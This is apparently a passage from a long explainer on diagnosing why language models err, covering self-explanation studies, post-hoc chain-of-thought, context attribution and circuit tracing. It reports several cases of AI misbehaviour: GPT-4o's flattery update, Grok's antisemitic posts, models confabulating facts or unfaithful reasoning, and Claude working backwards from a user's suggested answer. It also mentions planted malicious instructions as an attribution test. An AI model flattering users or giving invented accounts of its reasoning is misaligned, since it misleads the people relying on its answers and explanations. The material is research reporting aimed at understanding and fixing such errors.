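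A user can run a simpler version of this test by asking the model what small edit to the prompt would change its answer, then trying that edit in a new chat. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that the share of such edits that worked was about 12 percentage points higher with each doubling in model size. This suggests that asking for an edit is more worthwhile with a large model.

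An edit can succeed even if the model hasn't found the cause. For example, adding "the answer is 9.8" to the decimal question would probably correct the answer without showing what was wrong with the original prompt. The study therefore also checked whether the edits stayed close to the original text.

### What a model knows about itself

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes privileged access as a way of knowing one's own states that is not open to others. For example, people usually know whether they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, while everyone else has to infer it. If models have something similar, their explanations could contain information that an outside model can't get from the conversation. The attention mechanism makes this possible, but that doesn't mean it happens.

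Mayne and colleagues tested for it by replacing a model's explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer, then measuring the NSG again. Models' own explanations had a higher NSG in all five families, even when the outside model was stronger. The advantage was largest for the GPT-5 family, with an NSG of 35.9% for its own explanations and 31.7% for explanations from other families. It was smallest for Gemma 3, at 35.0% and 33.2%.

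Mayne and colleagues see this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. The advantage is consistent but small, since explanations from other models gave 88% to 95% of the benefit. Similarity between models could also explain the advantage. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites a study of judgments about language in which similarity largely accounted for the apparent advantage of a model reporting on itself. Mayne and colleagues only compared against explanations from other model families, so they can't rule out that a closely related model's explanations would have helped just as much.

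Other experiments have had mixed results on whether a model can report on itself more accurately than another model can. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour and another to predict the first model's behaviour from the same data, and the first model was more accurate. *In-Context Neurofeedback* reports that Song and colleagues asked models to estimate their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token, and that another model reading the same text could estimate it equally well. Karvonen and colleagues also found no advantage when they trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict their own and each other's reactions to edited prompts, with 23,944 examples in each case. They suggest that the advantage may be fragile or may need more training data on such varied prompts.

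A user who distrusts an assistant's explanation of its error can show the whole conversation to a different strong model and lose little by relying on that model's explanation instead. The second explanation can't be biased toward an earlier answer of the second model's own, but if the two models agree, that is only weak confirmation, because both may have the same false assumptions.

### Reasoning written after the decision

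A model may have settled on an answer before it writes its chain of thought, though readers tend to assume that the reasoning led to the answer because it appears first. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) looked for signs of this in five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models answered yes-or-no questions on anachronisms, logic, social behaviour and sport.

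The researchers recorded the activations at the last token before the reasoning began. They averaged the activations for questions the model went on to answer with yes, and subtracted the average for those it answered with no. The result is a direction that separates the two answers and can be used as a probe. The probe's score is the probability that, on new questions, it ranks a random yes case above a random no case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The probe scored above 0.9 on most tasks, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logic, the task where writing out the reasoning improved accuracy most.

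The probe shows that information about the answer was present early, but it doesn't show that the model used it. Cox and colleagues therefore steered the models towards the wrong answer on questions they had answered correctly. While a model wrote its reasoning, they added a multiple of the direction to its activations at every token. This changed answers more often than an equally large push in an unrelated direction.

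When asked a sports question about Lionel Messi, the unsteered model stated a true premise and answered correctly. Under steering, it wrote that Messi was a basketball player and gave the wrong answer. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation, because the model invents a fact that supports the answer. They use the term non-entailment for other cases, where the model stated only true facts but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

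Confabulation is more troublesome than non-entailment for someone trying to correct an error, because non-entailment at least leaves a visible gap between the reasoning and the answer. In the Messi example, the model could already answer correctly, and the change to its activations caused the error. But the reasoning looks like a simple gap in knowledge, so a helpful user would tell the model which sport Messi plays.

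The experiment shows that models can write such reasoning, but not how often ordinary errors lead to it. The steering continued while the model was writing, so it may have directly caused the false statement about Messi rather than making the model defend a decision it had already made. The models were also small, and few answers changed when the researchers repeated the experiment on a reasoning model.

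Karvonen and colleagues found similar gaps in Qwen3-8B's reasoning without altering its activations. When a user asked the model to choose two shows from a list of 14, it always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which came first. Its reasoning cited the show's popularity, but when the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. When another user asked for an alternative history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator, the model described the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses. Most of its chains of thought didn't mention how it would portray him, so a reader could not have found the cause there. Replacing Wilson with a fictional name largely solved the problem, which suggests that the model's knowledge of the real man overrode the instruction.

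Some chains of thought do contribute to the model's answer, however. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to solve the task. The weak probe on logic questions fits this finding. A chain of thought is therefore better evidence about an error in a long calculation than about a wrong answer to a question the model could answer immediately.

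A chain of thought can influence a model's answer even when the model does not need it. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of the answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they inserted faulty reasoning for the anachronism questions, every model changed more than half of its answers. Correcting a bad step in the reasoning may therefore fix the answer even if that step did not cause the original error.

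A wrong answer is not a sign of unfaithful reasoning. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent relation between faithfulness and correctness across models and datasets, but models tended to be less certain of their less faithful answers, judging by the probabilities they gave to possible answers. In early experiments by Mayne and colleagues, explanations likewise helped prediction more when the model expressed higher confidence. An explanation is most suspect when the model was unsure of the answer, whether or not the answer was right.

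### Training models to explain themselves

If researchers can measure faithfulness, they can also try to train models for it. But a faithful explanation of one model's answer may be false for another model, so the training data has to come from the behaviour of the model being trained rather than from a shared set of correct explanations.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used one-word explanations. They blanked out each word of a text in turn and measured how much the probability of the model's answer fell. In "I hate waking up early", for example, "hate" might have the largest effect on a negative rating. They then trained two older models, Tulu-2 7B and 13B, to name the word with the largest effect, blank it out, or replace it with one that would reverse the answer. An explanation passed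 the test if the edit changed the answer.

After training, the share of explanations that passed rose in 15 of 18 settings. The best result came when the larger model replaced words in short messages, with the share rising from 30% to 60%. In the other 17 settings, more than half of the explanations still failed. Only 30% to 44% of the training examples themselves passed the same test on the short-message dataset. Doi and colleagues also report signs that the improvement carried over to longer explanations and unfamiliar tasks.

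Cheah and colleagues rewarded models for mentioning an added word or opinion only if it had changed their decision. In their example, a model is asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. If adding the word "secretly" changes its answer from kindness to a wish for credit, its explanation should mention the word. Training raised the correlation between an addition's influence and its mention in the explanation from near zero to as much as 0.66, and to 0.69 on datasets the models had not trained on. But the models mostly learned to report the kind of influence they were trained on, rather than to explain themselves in general. A model trained on random words reached at most 0.18 when the influence was a user's opinion, and training on opinions did not help with random words at all.

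The same study found that detecting an influence and disclosing it are separate skills. Models trained only to answer yes or no could often tell whether a word had changed their decision, but when asked for an explanation, they still tended to write that the word had no effect. A product might therefore get better information by asking a trained model about one suspected cause at a time than by asking an open question. All these gains may partly reflect changes in the models' decisions, because the researchers recorded the influences before training and did not update them.

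Karvonen and colleagues got broader results by using their collection of natural behaviour. They trained the two Qwen models on roughly 37,000 and 40,000 questions about whether a particular edit would change a response. The models improved on new conversations, prompts from a different source and planted hints, none of which were in the training data. On the new conversations, they were about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8.

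Training the same models to write full explanations worked less well. Qwen3.5-397B became more accurate at telling when a hint had mattered, rising from 59% to 68%. Qwen3-8B only learned to cite hints whether or not they had mattered, naming the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where that opinion had changed the verdict and in 82% of those where it had not. The training taught the models the style of a good diagnosis better than it taught them to make one. On natural behaviour, the trained explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because they made confident, specific claims about causes that were often wrong.

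In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li and colleagues trained models to describe their internal features and causal structure, and found that a model could learn to explain itself better than other models could explain it. It also needed much less training data, according to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) objects that this advantage is a consequence of the architecture. A model already computes with its own activations, while another model must first learn to translate them, so the advantage doesn't require anything like human introspection. This is a fair objection to the word "introspection", but a developer who wants a model to report on its activations still has good reason to train that model rather than another one.

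Explanations might become outdated when a developer updates the model. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) offers some evidence that they can stay accurate. In its experiment, a model learned to explain how hints affected its exam answers while also learning new behaviour on nonsense questions, without explanations. It correctly explained its behaviour on new nonsense questions 79.8% of the time. A comparison model that had never seen the nonsense questions explained this behaviour only at chance level, so the first model had not simply memorized a set of explanations. However, both kinds of question used the same hint format, and training has worked best when the format is the same.

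### Judging explanations by their use

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that the usual tests of faithfulness don't suit self-explanations, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt, and trivial changes such as removing a comma can affect the result. The model may also answer from general knowledge instead of the text it was given, in which case deleting the supposedly important words changes nothing. They want researchers to pay more attention to actionability, the degree to which an explanation helps people make decisions and act.

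Researchers can deal with random variation by repeating the test, as Karvonen and colleagues did with 30 responses per prompt. Sensitivity to trivial changes is harder to handle, because a single edit tells researchers little if almost any edit would change the answer. Karvonen and colleagues filtered out such cases, which makes their results cleaner but leaves those errors unexplained. The argument about ignored text is weaker, because if an explanation attributes an answer to certain words and the answer stays the same without them, the explanation is probably wrong. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that such behaviour can count as evidence of unfaithfulness.

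Their criticism is also narrow and explicitly excludes simulatability. Mayne and colleagues use real cases instead of artificial edits, which avoids one of the problems the critics mention. The critics don't want to abandon faithfulness, since they call actionability a complement to it and "not a substitute".

For explanations of errors, usefulness and faithfulness are easier to test together than this debate suggests. If the parameter names in randomNum explain the error, renaming them should help, so trying that remedy tests the explanation. One attempt is not enough, because Gemma still made the mistake most of the time with the explanatory comment. A user who added the comment and happened to get the right answer would wrongly believe that the model had only lacked information. Ten attempts with each version would almost certainly show that renaming the parameters was the better remedy.

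## Tracing an error to the prompt, the documents, the training data or the service

Renaming the parameters of randomNum nearly eliminated Gemma's mistake, but someone first had to suspect the names. When a prompt includes twenty pages of retrieved text, there may be hundreds of possible causes. A program can test them by removing parts of the text and measuring how the probability of the wrong statement changes. Tracing an error to the training data or a fault in the service requires other methods, because neither is in the prompt.

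### Removing parts of the text

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sources that support a statement from sources that cause a model to write it. The difference matters most for errors. If a model misreads a correct document, searching the prompt for support for the false statement finds nothing, but removing the misread passage should still make the statement less likely.

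ContextCite splits the text into parts, usually sentences, and keeps or drops each one at random with equal chance. It then computes the probability that the model would write the same statement after reading what is left. The model doesn't have to write a new answer, since the software can read off the probability of each token in the old one. After a few dozen rounds, ContextCite fits a linear model to the results:

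log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Here p is the probability of the statement, b is a constant, each v is 1 if the software kept that part and 0 if it dropped it, and each w is that part's attribution, a score for how much it contributed. The left side is the log-odds. Unlike probabilities, log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so effects on them add up more naturally. The fitting procedure, called LASSO, penalizes large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences.

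Suppose a shop's assistant tells a customer that refunds are available for 90 days. It had three documents to work from: the refund policy, which correctly gives 30 days; an old forum post, which gives 90; and a page about delivery.

| Documents kept | Probability of "90 days" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 73% | 1 |
| Policy and forum post | 73% | 1 |
| Forum post and delivery page | 88% | 2 |
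| Forum post | 88% | 2 |
| Policy and delivery page | 2% | −4 |
| Policy | 2% | −4 |
| Delivery page | 5% | −3 |
| None | 5% | −3 |

These figures exactly match a constant of −3 and weights of +5 for the forum post, −1 for the policy and 0 for the delivery page, though LASSO would shrink the weights a little. The forum post caused the error. The policy made the error less likely, but not by enough to prevent it. The shop should remove the post, which would help much more than making the policy easier to read.

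Three documents have only eight combinations, so a program can try them all. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, about the weather in Antarctica, the text had 98 sentences and 32 random removals were enough. The number of removals needed depends mainly on how many sentences matter, and grows only slowly with the length of the text. The method still takes about 32 times as much computation as writing the answer, but the removals can be run in parallel and only when a user asks.

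Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. Removing the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest lowered the probability of a statement at least as much as removing those chosen by other methods. Attention weights, which show how strongly the model draws on each earlier token, worked nearly as well for Llama but poorly for Phi. When the researchers planted malicious instructions in the text, ContextCite ranked them as most influential more than 95% of the time. This is strong evidence that it can find planted instructions, but it is harder to find the cause of an error when three sentences each contribute a little.

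Researchers have since reduced the computation needed by using many removals to learn which parts of the attention mechanism track influence. The software can then attribute a new answer without further removals. Some products don't reveal token probabilities, so *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) requests ten responses after each removal and counts how many contain the answer in question.

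CafGa also lets users choose how to divide the text into parts for scoring. In one example, a customer won't eat raw meat, and GPT-4o-mini correctly advised against a restaurant that serves only steak tartare. Fidelity, which measures how well the ranking of parts predicts the effect of removing and restoring text, was 0.77 with whole sentences and rose to 0.96 when the user separated phrases such as "signature and only dish". The scores show which phrases mattered but not how the model combined them, so Boyle and colleagues overstate the result when they write that it confirmed the model had reasoned correctly.

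### Where removal misleads

Suppose the shop's search tool had found two copies of the forum post and nothing else. The log-odds of the error are 2 if the model reads either copy or both, and −3 if it reads neither. Removing one copy changes nothing, so a test that removes one document at a time would show no effect for either. Random removal does better and gives each copy a weight of 2.5. But the linear model then predicts that deleting one copy would cut the probability of the error from 96% to 68%, when it would stay at 88%. With five copies, each weight would fall to about 0.3, so the post would seem to have little effect even though it caused the error.

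Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their linear model to struggle with such repetition. They suggest setting aside a few removals and checking whether the weights predict their effects. Another remedy is the Shapley value, which averages a document's contribution over every possible order of adding the documents. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* puts the practical limit for exact calculation at around six documents. That 2026 paper also criticizes the usual linear shortcut for treating the documents as independent, since texts collected to answer one question tend to overlap. Duplicated causes are therefore probably common.

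Errors can also build on each other within an answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." If the birth year is wrong, removing the source of that year may barely affect the score of the second sentence, because the model still has the first sentence as input. Someone tracing a wrong age should therefore start from the earliest wrong sentence in the answer.

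Removing text can even create a new false statement. In another of their examples, John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Removing the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John, so the statement about San Francisco becomes false.

A low score may be correct even for a document that supports the statement, because the model may have learned the information in training and produced the statement without relying on the document. If every document scores near zero, and the documents don't repeat each other, the training data is a reasonable place to look next.

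Running the model again with only the highest-scoring parts can correct an answer. This improved Llama's accuracy on two sets of questions, probably because the model had found the right passages but other text had interfered. In the shop's case, though, keeping only the forum post would raise the probability of the error from 73% to 88%.

Many assistants also print citations, which are meant to show support for a statement but may not reveal what caused an error. They are least reliable when the software summarizes documents before the model reads them. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested a summarizer that reduced the text to about 8% of its length. In an automatic check, the citations had a precision of 0.86 against the summaries but only 0.12 against passages recovered from the original documents. Some of that gap may come from failures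 to recover the right passage. Even so, when a user sees a false statement next to a citation, the error may have come from the summarizer rather than the cited page.

### Matching an answer to training text

If the documents don't explain an error, a user might look for the false statement in the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the OLMo models. Their developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes their training data, which for one model comes to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

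OLMoTrace finds the longest word-for-word matches between an answer and the training data. An index sorts every position in the training data by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words, so the tool can find a phrase without scanning everything. It keeps the matches with the rarest words, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the conversation. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of ordinary length.

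In one example, an OLMo model stated that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. The tool highlighted the words and showed a web page that contained them, so the user could judge whether the page was reliable. A user could just as easily look up a false statement copied from an unreliable page. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents the tool shows as causes of the output, or even as evidence for it.

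Training text that matches a model's error may not have caused it. Suppose an OLMo model wrote that "9.11 is larger than 9.8", and the tool found those words in a discussion of software versions. The model might have learned the association from thousands of other version lists that are worded differently, in which case deleting the discussion would not fix the error. If the cause was a shortage of decimal comparisons in the training data, there would be no text to match.

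Small changes in wording can also hide the true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code in which the researchers had renamed the variables and functions. OLMoTrace worked well on snippets of seven tokens, but it often failed to rank the true source first for snippets longer than about 15 tokens. Each new name breaks a match, leaving short pieces that occur in many documents.

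The matches may also lie outside the part of the answer that the user cares about. When *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the tool on a model's moral judgments, 86% of the matching tokens were in the reasoning, 12% in the explanation and about 1% in the decision itself. A decision is presumably only a few words long, so it would contain few matches. Someone who clicked the highlights would still learn mostly about the phrases around the judgment.

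Proving that a training document caused the error would require knowing what the model would have written if its developer had trained it without that document. Retraining a large model for every suspected document would take far too much computation. Influence functions estimate the effect of leaving a document out by using gradients, which measure how small changes to the model's parameters affect its output. Liu and colleagues consider this method too computationally demanding for trillions of training tokens.

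*TRAK* (2023) tested an estimate that requires less computation on a smaller problem. In the benchmark it used, researchers fine-tune an existing model on a set of abstracts and select the facts that it gets right only afterwards, so the cause must be in those abstracts. A user of a chat assistant doesn't have a similarly small set of texts to search.

### Steerling, a model built to show its sources

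The company Guide Labs has tried to make tracing easier by changing the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes its Steerling-8B, which can attribute each chunk of its output to input tokens, concepts and training data. Unlike most language models, Steerling doesn't have to write strictly from left to right, because it fills in masked positions within blocks of 64 tokens.

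Just before the final layer, the model divides its activations into three parts. One is a weighted sum of about 33,000 known concepts, which have labels that people can read. Another is a weighted sum of about 100,000 unknown concepts that the model formed during training. The third, the residual, is whatever remains. Because the final layer is linear, the score of each possible token is an exact sum:

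token score = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

If a token's score of 10 consisted of 6 from known concepts, 3 from unknown ones and 1 from the residual, a user could see which known concepts made up the 6. On text held back from training, the known and unknown concepts together accounted for 87.6% of the contributions to the scores. Because this figure includes the unknown concepts, it isn't the share of the reasons that people could name.

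The sum is exact only for the last step. If a concept for software versions raised the score of "9.11", the panel could show this but not why the earlier layers had activated that concept. A concept's label may also be incomplete. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The number shown for that concept's contribution would be correct, but a reader would misunderstand the reason for the output.

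A commenter in a forum discussion of *Steerling-8B* suspects that training the model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. The design partly answers this objection, because the concepts directly affect the token scores. But the labels may not describe everything those concepts contain.

Steerling's input attribution estimates how much each input token affected the output by comparing the token with a mask. The software moves from the mask to the real token in small steps and adds up the estimated effects. Masks appeared throughout Steerling's training, so it learned to treat them as missing information. With an ordinary model, deleting words can produce text unlike anything it was trained on.

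The training-data attribution is much weaker evidence of cause. It retrieves the training chunks most similar to the output, which the technical report describes as "Similarity not causation". The earlier release post, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), had claimed to show the training data that "drove the output". The technical report also argues that the similarity is meaningful when the same model represents both the output and the training text. But Guide Labs built the index of training text with a different model and trained a small network to translate between the two models' representations. A retrieved chunk's rank might therefore depend partly on the translation.

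Users can't yet trace an output to the input, concepts and training data in one tool. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) describes an invitation-only chat product in which clicking on a chunk shows its concepts and the most similar training text. Input attribution was still to come. Guide Labs' public software has notebooks for input and concept attribution but doesn't directly support training data attribution. Users can also strengthen or weaken concepts to change an output. These tools work only for Steerling's own answers, so they can't explain a mistake by another company's assistant.

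### Faults in the service

Some causes leave no evidence that a user could examine. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse poor ideas. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI later wrote that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

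The update also included changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have caused the problem. Either copy of the duplicated forum post was enough to cause that error, but perhaps no single change was enough to cause this one, so testing the changes separately could miss the problem.

ChatGPT couldn't have found this cause in a conversation, because the rewards existed only during training. If a user had asked why it praised a terrible business plan, it could have pointed to encouraging phrases in the user's message. Those phrases might have contributed, but they wouldn't explain why the same message had received a more critical reply a week earlier.

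Anthropic's account of three faults in August and September 2025 describes causes that a model is even less able to observe. A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first and, after a routine change to how Anthropic balanced the load, 16% in the worst hour. Another fault sometimes gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer. The third was a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, and it could make the software drop the most probable token.

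In that last case, Claude could have computed the right probabilities and still produced the wrong word. Neither the conversation nor the model's activations would have shown why. Claude would then have read the wrong word as part of its own answer and could easily have invented a reason for it.

Anthropic's routine tests missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. User reports helped reveal the problems more than asking Claude to explain its strange answers did, although the symptoms differed between platforms and didn't point to a single cause.

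Companies write such accounts about their own failures, and outsiders can rarely check them. The accounts also describe faults across many users, not individual answers. Even in the worst hour, 84% of requests to Sonnet 4 went to the right servers, so a wrong answer at that time may well have had another cause.

### Grok's published instructions

Outsiders can check a little more when a company publishes its system prompt, the instructions the software places before each conversation. xAI began publishing Grok's system prompt in May 2025, after the chatbot brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. The company blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt.

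In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI later blamed instructions that an update had brought back through outdated code. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Before xAI gave this account, a different instruction had looked like an obvious explanation. The published prompts showed that xAI had recently added a line telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, which the company then deleted.

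xAI reported that it had found these lines through experiments that removed parts of the instructions, the same basic method as ContextCite's. Outsiders with only the published prompt could have run a similar test on the line that looked suspicious, but not on instructions they couldn't see.

Grok had more information about its fault than ChatGPT or Claude had about theirs, because it could read its system prompt. During the May incident, Grok told some users that its creators had instructed it to accept the genocide as real, which was a useful lead. But the prompt wouldn't have shown Grok that the change was unauthorized, and reading a list of instructions doesn't reveal which of them changed the answer.

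## Finding the cause in internal features and circuits

Removing a line from Grok's prompt can show that the line changed the answer, but not what the model did with it. To find that out, researchers have to record the model's activations while it makes the error, pick out the parts that are unusually active, trace how these parts influence one another, and then change some of them to see whether the error goes away. This requires access to the model's internals, which a developer has but the user of a chat product normally doesn't.

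### From activations to a suspected cause

The smallest part worth examining is a neuron, a unit that sits inside a layer and outputs a single number. Some neurons respond to one recognizable topic, but many respond to several unrelated ones, probably because a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate, simpler network that tries to pull these concepts apart. It converts a list of activations, h, into a much longer list of features, f, and then uses f to rebuild the original list as ĥ. Its training minimizes

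‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sum of the absolute values in f)

The first term is the rebuilding error. The second term grows with the number and strength of the active features, and λ sets its weight. The network therefore learns to describe each list of activations with only a few features. These features are often easier to name than neurons. Researchers usually name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

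The result is a list of concepts, without the steps that led from one to the next. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders, which predict the output of part of a layer from that part's input, rather than rebuilding the layer's activations. They again use only a few active features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a version in which each feature can contribute to all later layers. Their largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

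With these features, researchers can draw an attribution graph, a map of how the active features led to one particular output token. Each arrow's weight is the activation of the source feature multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target. If a "Texas" feature had an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", it would contribute 2. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the software drops the weakest, which typically removes nine-tenths of the features and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. People then group similar features by hand.

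The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), demonstrates the method on a correct answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". A weaker path led directly from Dallas to Austin. If the Texas step is real, replacing it should change the answer, so the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". They made this change in Claude itself, not in the transcoder's imitation, so it counts as a test of the graph.

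### Bible verses and the number 9.11

In 2024, the research lab Transluce released Monitor, an interface that picks out the neurons behind a model's answer and groups them by topic. Monitor depends on labels for the neurons. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) supplied these for every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Sandoval later tested the same model with different prompt layouts.

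Transluce used Monitor to examine a model's claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.8 and found neurons tied to Bible verses, among others. Removing the Bible-verse neurons raised the model's accuracy on number comparisons by 21 percentage points. A model that partly treated the numbers as verse references would tend to put 9.11 after 9.8, because verse 11 comes after verse 8 in a chapter.

The experiment supports telling a user that neurons which respond to Bible verses contribute to errors in comparisons of this kind, but not that "the assistant mixed up your decimals with Bible verses." The 21 points are an average over many comparisons, so they can't show that these neurons caused the error in any one user's chat. Someone would have to remove the neurons on that user's prompt and see whether the answer changed. Even if it did, confusion with Bible verses might not be the reason, because the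 same neurons may also respond to section numbers or software versions, and removing them removes everything they do.

A fuller explanation would also have to account for two of Sandoval's results. Llama compared 8.7 and 8.12 correctly, although 8.12 looks as much like a Bible reference as 9.11 does, and the plain layout removed the 9.11 error. Perhaps the chat layout makes the Bible neurons more active, or perhaps something specific to 9.11, such as the date of the September 11 attacks, strengthens their effect. Comparing the neurons' activity across the layouts would be an easy first check.

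Even so, the explanation has some practical value, because it points towards stating that the numbers are decimals.

### A familiar name and an invented paper

Language models learn from text in which a sentence about someone's sport nearly always ends with a sport. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the chat format, and it wrote "Pickleball". When they used the chat format to ask which sport Batkin plays, it apologized and wrote that it could find no definitive record of him. Later training had taught the model to decline, and the researchers wanted to know how declining works and why it sometimes fails.

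In the graph, the chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group. When the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the group, so the model answers.

The researchers examined Claude's wrong answer when asked to name one paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the study, Claude replied that it couldn't confidently name one. On the Karpathy question, several of the known-name and known-answer features were active, though less so than for Jordan. The researchers then changed the features directly.

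| Question | Change to the features | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Activated "known answer" | Named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Batson's paper | Activated "known answer" | Invented an answer |
| Karpathy's paper | Strongly suppressed "known answer" | Eventually declined to answer |
| Jordan's sport | Suppressed "known answer" | Sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" |
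| Jordan's sport | Activated "unknown name" | Still did not decline |

A user who had received the wrong paper could be told, "The model recognized Karpathy's name, and this switched off its usual refusal to guess." For this prompt, the evidence supports most of that sentence, since activating the features produced invented answers and suppressing them produced a refusal. But "switched off" slightly overstates the evidence, because the changes had to be large compared with the features' normal activity and the result in the last row of the table went against expectations. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

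The sentence also explains only why Claude answered at all, so it wouldn't help a user who wants to know why Claude chose that paper. Lindsey and colleagues think Claude made a reasonable guess, since Karpathy is known for deep learning and the paper is a classic of the field, but their interventions concern only the decision to answer.

It is less certain how far the account extends to other invented facts. Lindsey and colleagues traced one natural case in detail. They note that Ferrando and colleagues had earlier used sparse autoencoders and also found features for known and unknown names that affect whether a model answers. In *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025) studied a different model, OLMo 2, and reached a different explanation. They found more invented facts when the model's internal representation of the context was less coherent, with a correlation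 of −0.863. This correlation is strong, but it is weaker evidence of cause than an intervention, because a third factor, such as an obscure topic, could produce both the low coherence and the invented facts. The two accounts may describe different stages of the same error.

If the known-name account is right, questions about an obscure detail of a familiar person or topic are riskier than questions about someone who doesn't appear in the model's training data. Pasting a list of Karpathy's publications into the chat would help more than telling the model to be more careful.

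### The carrying method that Claude described

In another of Anthropic's examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly gave 95 as the sum of 36 and 59 but incorrectly explained how it got the answer. When asked, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens.

The attribution graph shows that the model computed the answer differently from how it explained it. One path estimated the sum at about 92. Another used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Combining the two results gave 95. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. A model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in text, but it learns to compute sums through a separate process that no text describes.

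Ameisen and colleagues tested the two paths by suppressing parts of them. Suppressing the features for the final 6 made Claude answer 98, which looks as if it had added 9 to itself and kept the rough size. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but Claude answered 91, and the researchers warn against reading too much into such numbers. The 98 doesn't rule out carrying, because the school method also gives 98 for 39 + 59. The activations are better evidence against carrying, because suppressing the last-digit features left the features for a sum near 92 mostly intact, and suppressing the rough-size features didn't affect the last-digit path. If Claude were carrying, the tens would depend on the last digits.

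The user could be told, "The model estimated the size of the sum, worked out the last digit separately and combined the two." The experiments support this well for 36 + 59. The stronger claim that the model did no carrying is less certain, because the graph is incomplete. Claude's own account was partly right, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9.

The difference would matter if the model had got the sum wrong. Someone who believed the school account would look for a forgotten carry, which gives 85. Under the two-path account, the mistake could also be of another kind, such as a correct last digit attached to a wrong estimate. Asking for written steps before the answer could help, because the carried 1 then becomes part of the text and the model can use it.

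Lindsey and colleagues also found that the model made up its working on a harder problem, which was to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. Claude can't compute that cosine directly. When the user mentioned having worked out the answer as 4, Claude gave the cosine as 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved Claude away from 0.8. When the researchers suggested other answers, Claude's working consistently ended at those instead. "It worked backwards from your suggestion" is therefore one of the best-supported explanations in the paper, and it is useful because the user can leave the suggestion out next time. The graph does not show why Claude relied on the suggestion.

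### What the graphs leave out
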